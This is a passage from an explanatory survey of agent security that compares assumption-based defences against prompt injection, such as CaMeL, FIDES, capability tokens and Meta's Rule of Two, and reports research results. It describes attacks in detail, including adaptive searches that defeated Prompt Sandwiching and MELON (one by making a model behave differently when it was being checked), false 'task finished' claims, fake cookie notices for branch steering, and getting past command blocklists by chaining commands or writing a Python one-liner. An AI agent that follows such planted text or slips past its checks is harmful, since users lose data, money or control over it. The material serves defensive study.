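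The developers know that the assumption about side channels is false. An attacker may be able to learn a secret by measuring how long an operation takes. The proof is still valid, but it covers only the leaks in its model, which don't include this one. Anyone who reads the list can see that they need another defence against timing attacks, which they might not look for if they had heard only that the kernel has a proof of confidentiality.

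Much of what users care about lies outside the proof. The seL4 project warns that the proved properties may not cover everything users expect of the kernel, and that some properties are unavailable on some platforms. Anyone who builds a product on the kernel must also make sure the proof's assumptions hold in that product, for example by verifying the drivers of devices that write directly to memory. The proof covers only the kernel, so even a perfect kernel will let an AI agent with permission to send email do so when a stranger's message instructs it to.

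### Where verified systems failed

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, tested how well such assumptions hold. A distributed system runs on several servers that have to agree with one another even when a server crashes or the network loses a message. The researchers examined three of these systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, whose developers had proved important parts correct. They found 16 bugs:

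| Location | Bugs |
|---|---|
| "Shim layer", the code that connects the verified part to the network and disk | 11 |
| Verification tools | 3 |
| Specifications | 2 |
| Verified protocols | 0 |

Many of the bugs came from simple assumptions about the environment. Verdi's server, for instance, worked only if one call to the operating system returned a client's whole request. When the call returned only part of it, the server crashed. Verdi also used spaces and line breaks to separate commands but did not escape these characters in text from clients. A client could therefore hide a second command inside the first, much as in SQL injection.

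Another bug came from default reasoning. When a Verdi server restarted after a crash, it tried to open a saved snapshot of its data. If it could not open the file, it treated the snapshot as nonexistent. But a temporary shortage of memory could also keep the file from opening, and the server then carried on as though the operations recorded in the snapshot had never happened.

The specifications had gaps too. IronFleet's program executed each request only once, but its specification did not require this. Fonseca and colleagues disabled the protection by changing seven lines, and the altered program still passed verification. The developers replied that they had known about the gap and that, as they understood it, the property they had promised did not rule out executing a request more than once. A user who understood the property differently could have relied on a protection that was not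 guaranteed.

The proofs were still worth having, because Fonseca and colleagues searched specifically for protocol bugs for more than eight months and found none, although mature systems without proofs have many. The bugs they found were mostly where verified code met unverified code, in parts that typically had only a few hundred lines. However, they did not look for bugs in the operating system, the hardware or the core of the verifier, so the study doesn't show that those are any safer. It also covered only three systems, all research prototypes.

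The developers of these systems knew that their proofs depended on the shim layer, but "the shim layer is correct" is too broad an assumption to test. A tester can check a narrower one, such as "one call returns the whole request", by delivering a request in two pieces, and will quickly find that it is false. Fonseca and colleagues built a toolkit that runs such tests by duplicating network packets, interrupting disk writes and producing false error reports. It detects 13 of the 16 bugs, but they designed it after finding those bugs, so it may do less well on new ones.

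### Assumptions as reasons to stop looking

Most designers have no formal proof and are more likely to write down assumptions during threat modelling, when they go through a diagram of a planned system and ask what an attacker could do to each part. In STRIDE, a widely used method, they consider six kinds of threat, such as spoofing (pretending to be someone else) and tampering.

Van Landuyt and Joosen (2021), in *A descriptive study of assumptions in STRIDE security threat modeling*, collected 640 assumptions from 96 threat models of the same system, a service that delivers invoices and payslips. Master's students who knew the system from a course wrote 91 of the models, and experts wrote the other five. Each participant worked on paper for up to two and a half hours and considered four of the six kinds of threat. The researchers then classified each assumption by its purpose:

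| Purpose | Students' assumptions | Experts' assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Exclude a threat | 58% | 74% |
| Explain why a threat exists | 24% | 18% |
| Set a threat's priority | 16% | 3% |
| Unclear | 2% | 5% |

The participants thus used assumptions mainly as reasons to stop looking for threats. One wrote that encryption keys "are stored safely", which rules out several threats. By Yudkowsky's standard, this is a poor assumption because it restates what the designer wants. Analysts have to exclude some threats, since STRIDE generates more combinations of parts and threats than anyone can study. But if an assumption turns out to be false, someone has to reconsider every threat it excluded. That would be difficult here, because the students did not explain how 70% of their assumptions affected the threats, and the experts did not explain this for 58% of theirs.

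Van Landuyt and Joosen recommend recording which threats each assumption excludes, and why. They also describe a template by Adam Shostack, who has written a book on threat modelling. The template has spaces for what happens if the assumption is wrong and who will follow it up.

Only about 9% of the assumptions referred, even indirectly, to an attacker's aims or abilities, and about 12% to whether an outside party deserved trust. The researchers judged 39 of the students' 602 assumptions and one of the experts' 38 to be implausible. One of these was that delivery reports contain nothing useful to an attacker, but the reports reveal who has received or read a document.

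These figures cover only the assumptions people wrote down. The study did not measure how many important ones they left out or whether the lists would have made the service safer. The number of assumptions in a model had no discernible relation to the number of threats, so a longer list did not indicate a more thorough search for threats. There were too few experts for a firm comparison with the students. Van Landuyt and Joosen (2019) used the same method in an earlier study of privacy threats to a smart-metering system, *A descriptive study of assumptions made in LINDDUN privacy threat elicitation*. They describe the results of the two studies as largely similar.

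Threat-modelling software offered little help with assumptions at the time. Microsoft's tool had a free-text box, and SPARTA, the researchers' own tool for automating STRIDE, did not handle assumptions. A language model can read free text, but it can't find a condition that depends on facts missing from the text, as Lilienthal and Hong's experiment with tool descriptions showed.

### Why no test can show that a list is complete

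A successful attack shows that a system is insecure, but a year without one doesn't show that it is secure, because the next attack may work. Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, concludes from this asymmetry that no observation can refute a claim that some measure is necessary for security.

Herley and van Oorschot, in *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit*, give the example of the rule that a secure password needs at least eight characters, including letters, digits and special characters. Refuting the rule would require finding a secure password that breaks it. But nobody can observe that a password is secure, only that no one has guessed it so far. If we defined a secure password as one that withstands 10^14 guesses, we could easily find one that breaks the rule. But to conclude that it is safe from real attackers, we would also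 have to assume that they can't make more guesses than that.

As a result, security measures tend to accumulate. Defenders can learn from an attack that their measures are insufficient, but they have no way to observe that one was unnecessary. A list of assumptions behind a proof is easier to shorten. The seL4 developers could remove the compiler from their list because they found a way to establish the result without trusting it.

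Herley and van Oorschot are equally critical of people who treat a proof as a guarantee about the real world. Researchers had proved that a variant of SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote computers, was secure, but others attacked it by sending small pieces of encrypted data and learning a little about the contents from differences in how the receiving system reported errors. The designers of the mathematical model had left out those differences, in effect assuming that an attacker would learn nothing from an error.

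The argument about observation also applies outside security, since no number of safe crossings proves that a bridge will never collapse. Herley and van Oorschot accept that all generalizations from experience have this weakness. They want people in security to make claims that could turn out to be wrong, such as "People who follow this password rule lose fewer accounts," and they complain that nobody has run the trials to test that one.

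*Guarantees in Security* (2024) argues that claims of security should develop through counterexamples, as theories do in science and mathematics. Claims about the Needham-Schroeder protocol developed this way. Lowe's attack was a counterexample, which led to a repaired protocol, a conjecture that it was safe and then a proof.

Nobody can test "the system is secure" directly, so even an incomplete list of assumptions can help by giving testers specific claims to try to refute.

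### Testing against known attacks

Many developers of defences against prompt injection have listed attacks instead of assumptions. They collect texts that have worked before and measure how many still succeed. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) examined 12 defences, some against prompt injection and some against jailbreaks, in which users try to get a model to break its own rules. Most had originally shown attack success rates near zero.

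The researchers attacked each defence with methods that adjust after failed attempts. In one method, a language model proposes variations on an attack, a program scores the results, and the next round starts from the best ones. They also ran a competition with more than 500 human participants. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. On a selected set of cases, the automated search succeeded in 69%, while the human participants together succeeded in all.

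Several of these defences failed because of an assumption that fits in one sentence. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the retrieved text so that the model doesn't forget it. This assumes that an attack works by distracting the model from the request. The researchers' search found texts that presented the harmful action as a necessary step in the request, so repeating the request did not help. The attacks' success rate was as low as 1% with a fixed set of attacks and above 95% with the search.

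MELON, a defence against planted text, runs the model a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless request for a summary. If the model makes the same tool call in both runs, MELON attributes the call to the retrieved text. This assumes that planted text has the same effect whatever the user asked. Without knowledge of MELON, a search for attack texts found ones that triggered the harmful call only in the real run, and it succeeded 76% of the time. When the researchers gave the search a description of MELON, it produced texts that told the model to behave differently if it was summarizing, and the success rate rose to 95%.

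Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers a large computing budget and, in the tests of filters, let them see the filter's confidence score. Many real attackers have neither, and newer models resist injection better. The results therefore don't predict how often these defences would fail in ordinary use. They do show that a low attack success rate on a fixed set of attacks is weak evidence that a defence will stop an attacker who adapts.

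Collecting more attacks for training might seem to be the answer. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PIPETTE*, tested this with two automated attack tools, RL-Hammer and PISmith, on two small models. Against Qwen3-4B, PISmith broke 69% of 560 practice tasks and collected 7,132 successful attacks, while RL-Hammer broke 33% and collected 4,282. The researchers trained separate copies of each model on each collection, using either reinforcement learning or imitation of correct behaviour. They then tried three unfamiliar attacks on 40 other tasks. The table gives the number of tasks hijacked by the most successful of the three:

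| Model and training | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 of 40 | 19 of 40 |
| Llama-8B, reinforcement learning | 10 of 40 | 11 of 40 |
| Llama-8B, imitation | 6 of 40 | 8 of 40 |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 6 of 40 | 5 of 40 |

The larger collection produced the weaker agent in three of the four comparisons, but only the first difference is big. The others are one or two tasks. On Llama-8B the collections were also nearly the same size, with 1,783 and 1,671 attacks, so those rows are weak evidence about the effect of size. The experiment also doesn't show that training on attacks is harmful. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the researchers chose the 40 tasks because simple attacks had already succeeded on them against an unprotected Qwen3-4B, so both collections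 presumably made that model safer than no training would have.

He and colleagues suspect that the tools kept repeating themselves. Once a tool has hijacked an agent by saying that the user's task is finished, it earns its reward by reusing the trick on other tasks. Both tools have features meant to encourage variety, but a tool can satisfy them by rewording the same trick.

To check this, He and colleagues had a language model describe how each successful attack worked, leaving out details such as names and account numbers. An algorithm reduced the descriptions to a small set of recurring techniques, and another model scored, from 0 to 1, how well those techniques explained attacks from a separate collection. For RL-Hammer on Qwen3-4B, the score levelled off near 0.20 even as the tool found more attacks. PISmith's score stagnated or fell after the early rounds. Their own tool, PIPETTE, earns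 an extra reward for a successful attack that the known techniques don't explain, and its score reached about 0.60.

Attackers who could revise their text about 250 times hijacked agents trained with PIPETTE on only 0% to 10% of the 40 tasks, depending on the model. Variety may not fully explain this result, because PIPETTE also uses a different training method, in which the agent reasons about whether an action serves the user's task. A human attacker, or one with more attempts, might succeed more often.

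The grades for variety apply only within this experiment. *AutoPI* (2026) points out that there is no shared classification of injection techniques for comparing attacks and defences. A vendor who has tested an agent against 10,000 injections therefore can't say what share of the possible techniques those tests cover.

Sorting attacks by technique brings developers closer to identifying the assumptions that the attacks exploit. For example, a web page that falsely says the task is finished can fool an agent if the agent treats retrieved text as evidence of its own progress. A developer who has identified this assumption can keep the record of completed steps in the harness, where a web page can't change it, instead of training the agent on more and more wordings of the false claim.

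## Designs that remove an assumption instead of checking it

An agent whose harness records completed steps doesn't have to judge whether a web page describes the agent's progress accurately. Similarly, a site that hashes its passwords no longer depends on its password file staying secret. In both cases the designers first had to notice the assumption, but other designs remove a whole class of assumptions, including some that nobody has noticed.

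### Permitting what is named and refusing the rest

In 1975, Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder published principles for protecting information in computers. One of them, fail-safe defaults, is to refuse every access that no rule explicitly permits. The opposite policy is to allow every access that no rule forbids. Under either policy, the rules will have gaps. If a permission is missing, the system turns away somebody with a legitimate need, who will probably complain, but if a prohibition is missing, an attacker may get in without anybody noticing.

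A list of prohibitions protects a system only if it covers everything dangerous, and the qualification problem suggests that no such list is ever complete. A system that allows only what is explicitly permitted doesn't depend on having a complete list of dangers.

Coding agents can get around prohibitions on specific commands. *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) describes a fault that appeared in Claude Code in March 2026. When a command line joined several commands, the program checked only the first against its list of forbidden ones. Even without such a fault, an agent forbidden to open a file with the usual command can often open it with a one-line Python program.

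Bhattarai and Vu (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, apply the permission rule to agents. The model can only propose actions from a finite set that the developer defines. An ordinary program then decides whether to allow each action, using fixed rules and facts such as who the user is. An attacker's text can change what the model proposes, but not the rules the program applies. Bhattarai and Vu note that an agent with permission to send email can still send a harmful message, just as a person with that permission can.

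### Authority that comes with the request

David C compared language models to the confused deputy, which comes from a story that Norm Hardy published in 1988. A company's compiler had permission to write in a system directory because it kept usage statistics there. Users could name a file for the compiler's debugging output, and one user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The user didn't have permission to change that file, but the compiler did, so it overwrote the billing records.

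The compiler was acting partly for itself and partly for the user, and a file name doesn't show whose authority to use. Its programmers could have checked the user's rights, but they would have needed a check everywhere the compiler accepted a name. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are unforgeable tokens that each identify an object and grant the right to use it. The user hands the compiler a capability to write to the output file instead of giving the file's name. Users can't hand over a capability they don't have, so they can't direct the compiler to the billing file. The compiler no longer has to assume that users name only their own files.

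Zhou and colleagues built ELBA, which gives AI agents access to files through tokens called capabilities. The agent writes its actions as a program in Haskell, a language that can reject a program before it runs if the program breaks declared rules. The agent receives a token for one directory and can narrow it to a file inside, or pass a narrower token to a helper agent, but it can't turn text into a token. If an injected command names the computer's password file, the resulting program fails the check and never runs.

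Most agents are closer to Hardy's compiler, because they hold their user's permissions while strangers supply some of the names and addresses. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential may let an agent into a system but doesn't establish which actions it may take there. With capabilities, an agent asked to move a meeting could receive only the rights to edit that meeting and write to its participants. An attacker's instruction to forward the user's mailbox would then fail, however it was worded.

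A person or a model still has to decide which capabilities a request needs. If a model decides after reading a stranger's email, the stranger may influence the decision.

### A plan made before the agent reads anything

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind and elsewhere introduced in 2025, makes the decisions first. It builds on a 2023 proposal by Willison to divide the work between two models. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it handles a request:

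1. A privileged model reads the user's request, but no retrieved text, and writes a plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter, which is an ordinary program, runs the plan and makes the tool calls.
3. Where the plan needs a fact from untrusted text, the interpreter gives the text to a quarantined model. This model has no tools and returns a value in a set form, such as an email address.
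4. The interpreter labels each value with its sources and the people who may read it.
5. Before each tool call, a policy written by the developer examines the call and the labels on its arguments, then allows or refuses it.

CaMeL calls its labels "capabilities", although they are records about data and don't grant authority as Hardy's tokens do.

In an example from Nikolaou and colleagues, a plan reads the messages in a channel, has the quarantined model find Bob's email address in them, and sends "Meeting at 3pm" to that address. If an attacker posts an instruction to delete the user's files, CaMeL won't carry it out, because the plan has no deletion step and the model that reads the instruction can't call tools. CaMeL therefore doesn't have to assume that a model will recognize the instruction as mere text.

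The attacker can do better by posting a false address for Bob. The plan will run as written, but with the wrong recipient. As in the agent data injections that Choi and colleagues describe, the agent does the user's task with false data. This is why CaMeL also needs labels and policies. The address carries a label showing that it came from the channel, so a policy can block anything from being sent there. But the same policy will block Bob's real address if he posted it there himself.

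*Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) reports that CaMeL completes 67% of AgentDojo tasks, though the reference given for this figure leads to a different paper. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports that defences of this type lower task completion on AgentDojo by up to 30% compared with agents without them.

AgentDojo's standard attacks no longer show how much security these designs add. Zhou and colleagues ran CaMeL and ELBA with four recent models on the 105 attacks in the messaging tasks, and no attack succeeded, even when they switched the policies off. The loss in completed tasks was still measurable, and it depended on the design. ELBA completed about twice as many tasks as CaMeL with policies on, and about 15% more with them off.

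### Labels that follow the data

CaMeL's labels are an example of information-flow control, a method from the 1970s that restricts where data may go according to where it has been. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, present an agent called FIDES that uses two kinds of label. An integrity label marks data as trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label lists who may read it. When the agent derives *z* from *x* and *y*, it combines their labels:

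label(*z*) = label(*x*) ⊔ label(*y*)

A result computed from *x* and *y* is trusted only if both are, and only people allowed to read both can read it. If Ana, Ben and Carla can read one document and Ben, Carla and Dev can read another, only Ben and Carla can read a summary of the two.

FIDES has two basic policies. The first allows a consequential action, such as a payment, only if the decision to take it came from trusted data. A stricter version requires the action's details to come from trusted data too. The second policy allows the agent to send data only if every recipient is permitted to read it, which limits the harm even if an attacker has taken over the agent's reasoning. For example, an injected order to email a salary list to a stranger fails because the stranger isn't permitted to read the list.

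Labels are hard to use with language models because, as *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out, a model reads text from many sources as one stream, which obscures which sources shaped an answer. The safe choice is to give the answer the combined label of everything the model read. Reading one untrusted web page then makes all the agent's later decisions untrusted, an effect known as label creep.

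FIDES reduces label creep by hiding untrusted text from the model that plans. This model receives only a variable's name, which it can pass to a tool, so it can forward three emails without reading them. When the plan depends on an email's contents, a quarantined model can answer a narrow question, such as whether the email contains a meeting request. An attacker can make the answer wrong but can't put a command in a yes or no.

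The arrangement of agents matters too. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated thousands of tasks, without any language models, and counted how many tool calls introduced a sensitive label or ran under one. Labels spread further when agents had to pass information through intermediaries. With 4 sensitive calls out of 20, routing everything through a central coordinator affected about five percentage points more of the calls than direct contact did. Dividing the work among more agents helped, but connecting *n* agents directly takes

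*n*(*n* − 1) / 2

links, which is 10 for 5 agents and 190 for 20, and someone has to monitor them all. No arrangement prevented label creep altogether. Gregory and colleagues conclude that agents also need safe ways to relax a label. Their simulated agents never forgot anything and had no way to remove a label, so a real system might do somewhat better.

To find out what labels achieve when a model is completely fooled, Zhou and colleagues simulated that case. Whenever one of ELBA's helper agents read text containing an attack, they replaced its instructions with the attacker's text. Each model went through 735 runs:

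| Model | Attacks that succeeded, no policies | Attacks that succeeded, policies on | Tasks completed, no policies | Tasks completed, policies on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 42% | 0% | 71% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 37% | 0% | 76% | 42% |
| GPT-5.4 | 16% | 0% | 76% | 46% |
| Sonnet 5 | 27% | 0% | 67% | 40% |

With the policies on, security no longer depended on the model resisting an injection, but the agents failed between a third and almost half of the tasks they had completed with the policies off.

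### Limiting the harm whichever assumption fails

Developers can also limit the damage without predicting what will go wrong. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns against combining access to private data, exposure to text an attacker might control, and a way to send information out. An agent with all three can leak data if something misleads it. If the developer removes its ability to send information out, the theft fails whether the model obeyed a planted order, believed a forged sender, or made a mistake no one anticipated.

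Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the idea beyond theft. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in a session:

- It processes untrustworthy inputs.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It changes something or communicates with the outside.

If a task needs all three capabilities, a person should supervise the agent. The agent that moves meetings has all three, since it reads invitations from strangers, sees a private calendar and sends email. Its developer could let it see only the times of events, or have it prepare invitations for the user to send.

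An agent with only two of the properties can still do harm. An agent that reads strangers' comments and edits a public website has no private data to leak, but a planted comment might get it to vandalize the site. Meta presents the rule only as a way to avoid the most serious consequences.

The rule applies to a single session, and an agent's memory can also undermine it by carrying untrustworthy input into later sessions. In one session, an agent without private data might read a web page and save a false note. In the next, it might have access to the user's files and email but not to the web. The second session has all three properties, because the note should count as an untrustworthy input, even though each session seems to have only two.

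### What each design still assumes

These designs depend on fewer assumptions about the model's judgment, but each has assumptions of its own:

| Design | Remaining assumption | Who could make it false |
|---|---|---|
| List of permitted actions | A permitted action does little harm even with the wrong details | Anyone who can influence the details |
| Capabilities | The agent receives only the authority its task needs | A user or developer who grants too much |
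| Plan made before reading | The user's request is honest, and every branch of the plan is acceptable | Someone who tricks the user into pasting in a command, or a website that triggers the wrong branch |
| Information-flow labels | The labels and policies are correct, and no information escapes by an untracked route | A developer who mislabels a source, an intruder in a trusted account, or an observer who times the agent's actions |
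| Rule of Two | The developer has recognized all of the agent's inputs and powers | A user who connects a new tool, or an attacker who plants a false memory |

CaMeL and FIDES both trust the user's request. Tallam and Miller object that an attacker can use phishing to get a harmful request into the user's message. They suggest screening requests for suspicious phrases and web addresses, but screening brings back a list of prohibitions, which an attacker can avoid by rewording the request. They also point out that a summary can repeat an attacker's text to the user, who may then follow the attacker's instructions without the agent.

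Correct labels are harder to obtain than FIDES's test results suggest. With policies on, none of the AgentDojo attacks achieved a harmful result that the policies were meant to prevent. But Costa and colleagues had marked a field as untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks used it, and the developer of a real product has no list of future attacks to work from. The result shows that the checks work when the labels are right, but not that developers will get them right.

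Someone also has to write the policies. Tallam and Miller expect large companies, which may have hundreds of tools, to end up with duplicated and inconsistent rules. CaMeLoT, Nikolaou and colleagues' extension of CaMeL, can't find rules that a company forgot to write, but it makes some mistakes easier to catch by checking every path through a plan before the plan runs. Suppose a company requires approval before an agent disconnects a computer from the network, and the plan omits this approval. CaMeL would detect the omission only when it reached that step, perhaps after a long investigation. CaMeLoT returns the offending path to the planning model, which can add the approval.

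Planning in advance is harder when an agent works by looking at a screen and clicking, because the planning model has to prepare for screens it can't see. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard et al., 2026) adapted CaMeL to this setting. The plans contained about 40 branches on average, compared with about 4 for AgentDojo tasks, and roughly half of each plan went unused. On OSWorld, a test of ordinary computer tasks, the agents kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models.

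This brings back the qualification problem, because the planner has to list in advance what might happen. A missing branch usually only makes the task fail, since an attacker can't add steps to the plan. The greater danger is that an attacker can trigger a branch the plan already contains. For example, many plans include a step for closing a cookie notice, so an attacker can put a fake notice in an advertisement and get the agent to click through to a malicious site. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering.

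*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, 2026) found that branch steering attacks succeeded 89.5% of the time against an agent that planned in advance, only slightly less than the 94.4% against an ordinary agent. The paper's defence, COBRA, sets limits for each branch before the agent reads anything. The limits specify which sites the branch may contact and, if an approved description of the site is available, which operations it may perform and with what values. COBRA stopped every attack in the paper's test and kept 97% of the advance-planning agent's performance on ordinary tasks. However, the test counted an attack as successful only if the harmful action broke the limits in force, so it couldn't show whether those limits were too loose.

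Information can also escape through a side channel, a route that the labels don't track. Tallam and Miller give the example of a program that reads a secret number and requests a web page that many times. No request contains the secret, but the page's owner can learn it by counting the requests. FIDES doesn't prevent this because it tracks only direct flows of data. Costa and colleagues chose this design because blocking indirect flows would mostly mean forbidding the agent from taking any publicly visible action after it reads something secret.

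### Tasks that depend on what the agent reads

The main objection to isolation is that much of an assistant's work is acting on what other people write. An agent that ignores the content of emails will reject genuine approvals along with forged ones. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian consider this trade-off unavoidable for any fixed policy.

How much this costs depends on the work. Costa and colleagues classified the AgentDojo tasks by whether the right sequence of actions depends on the data, and measured how many tasks agents built on GPT-4o completed when nobody was attacking:

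| Environment | Tasks whose steps depend on data | Completed by ordinary agent, no policies | Completed by ordinary agent, policies on | Completed by FIDES, policies on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 5% | 75% | 37% | 59% |
| Travel | 10% | 70% | 73% | 41% |
| Banking | 44% | 99% | 38% | 53% |
| Messaging | 43% | 93% | 20% | 48% |

Many banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and do what it says, which the policies exist to prevent. But some of the loss came from the model's difficulty working with hidden variables. FIDES completed 41% of the travel tasks with GPT-4o and 68% with o1, a stronger model. Better models should reduce this part of the loss further, but they can't complete tasks that require an action the policies forbid.

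Kolluri and colleagues reply that the usual comparison is unfair because it measures an isolated agent, working without help, against an unprotected agent that nobody would trust to work alone. Many real products ask the user to approve each consequential action, so the researchers measured how many tasks an agent could finish without asking. With o3-mini, an agent that needed approval for every consequential action finished 24.3% of tasks without asking, and FIDES finished 50.1%. Their agent, Prudentia, finished 59.1% because it takes the policies into account when it plans.

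Asking the user can let the agent complete many of the remaining tasks. Prudentia can request approval for a single action or ask the user to endorse a piece of text, which then counts as trusted. If an email lists ten chores, one endorsement replaces ten approvals. With o4-mini, Prudentia needed 19 user interventions over all completed tasks, compared with 37 for FIDES, and completed nearly as many tasks.

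However, an endorsement covers everything in the text. If an attacker has hidden an eleventh chore in the email, the agent will trust it too. Separate approvals would at least have shown the user an eleventh action. Kolluri and colleagues assumed that people would stop harmful actions, and left the design of the approval screen for later work.

Verifying a source's identity can make some blocked tasks possible again without interrupting anyone. Costa and colleagues note that mail servers can authenticate a sender's address, so a developer could label the address as trusted while leaving the body untrusted. In the refund example, a policy could allow the payment if the approval came from the company's own record rather than the email. This works only where such a record exists, and it assumes that nobody has tampered with the record.

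For other tasks, there is no alternative to judging the text. In *Blocking at the Boundary*, Liu, Han and colleagues (2026) argue that an action shouldn't be blocked just because it depends on outside data, since legitimate actions often do too. Just before each consequential action, their auditor, a language model, examines what led to it. In one attack, a false notice said that a customer's earlier refund had never arrived, and the agent paid $3,612.59 again. On recorded runs of Claude Code and Codex, the auditor flagged 86% of the actions that advanced an attack and wrongly flagged 6% to 8% of the others. The auditor is far more permissive than strict isolation, but it missed about one harmful action in seven, even though the attackers in this test couldn't target it.

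Products already use coarser versions of these designs. Zhou and colleagues report that companies commonly confine agents to certain files and network connections, and that Chrome limits which websites its agent may read or change. According to Kolluri and colleagues, GitHub Copilot Chat lets its agent read without approval but requires approval for other tool calls. Such limits are easier to introduce than labels because one rule can cover many tasks, while FIDES and CaMeL need a label for each source of data and a policy for each tool.
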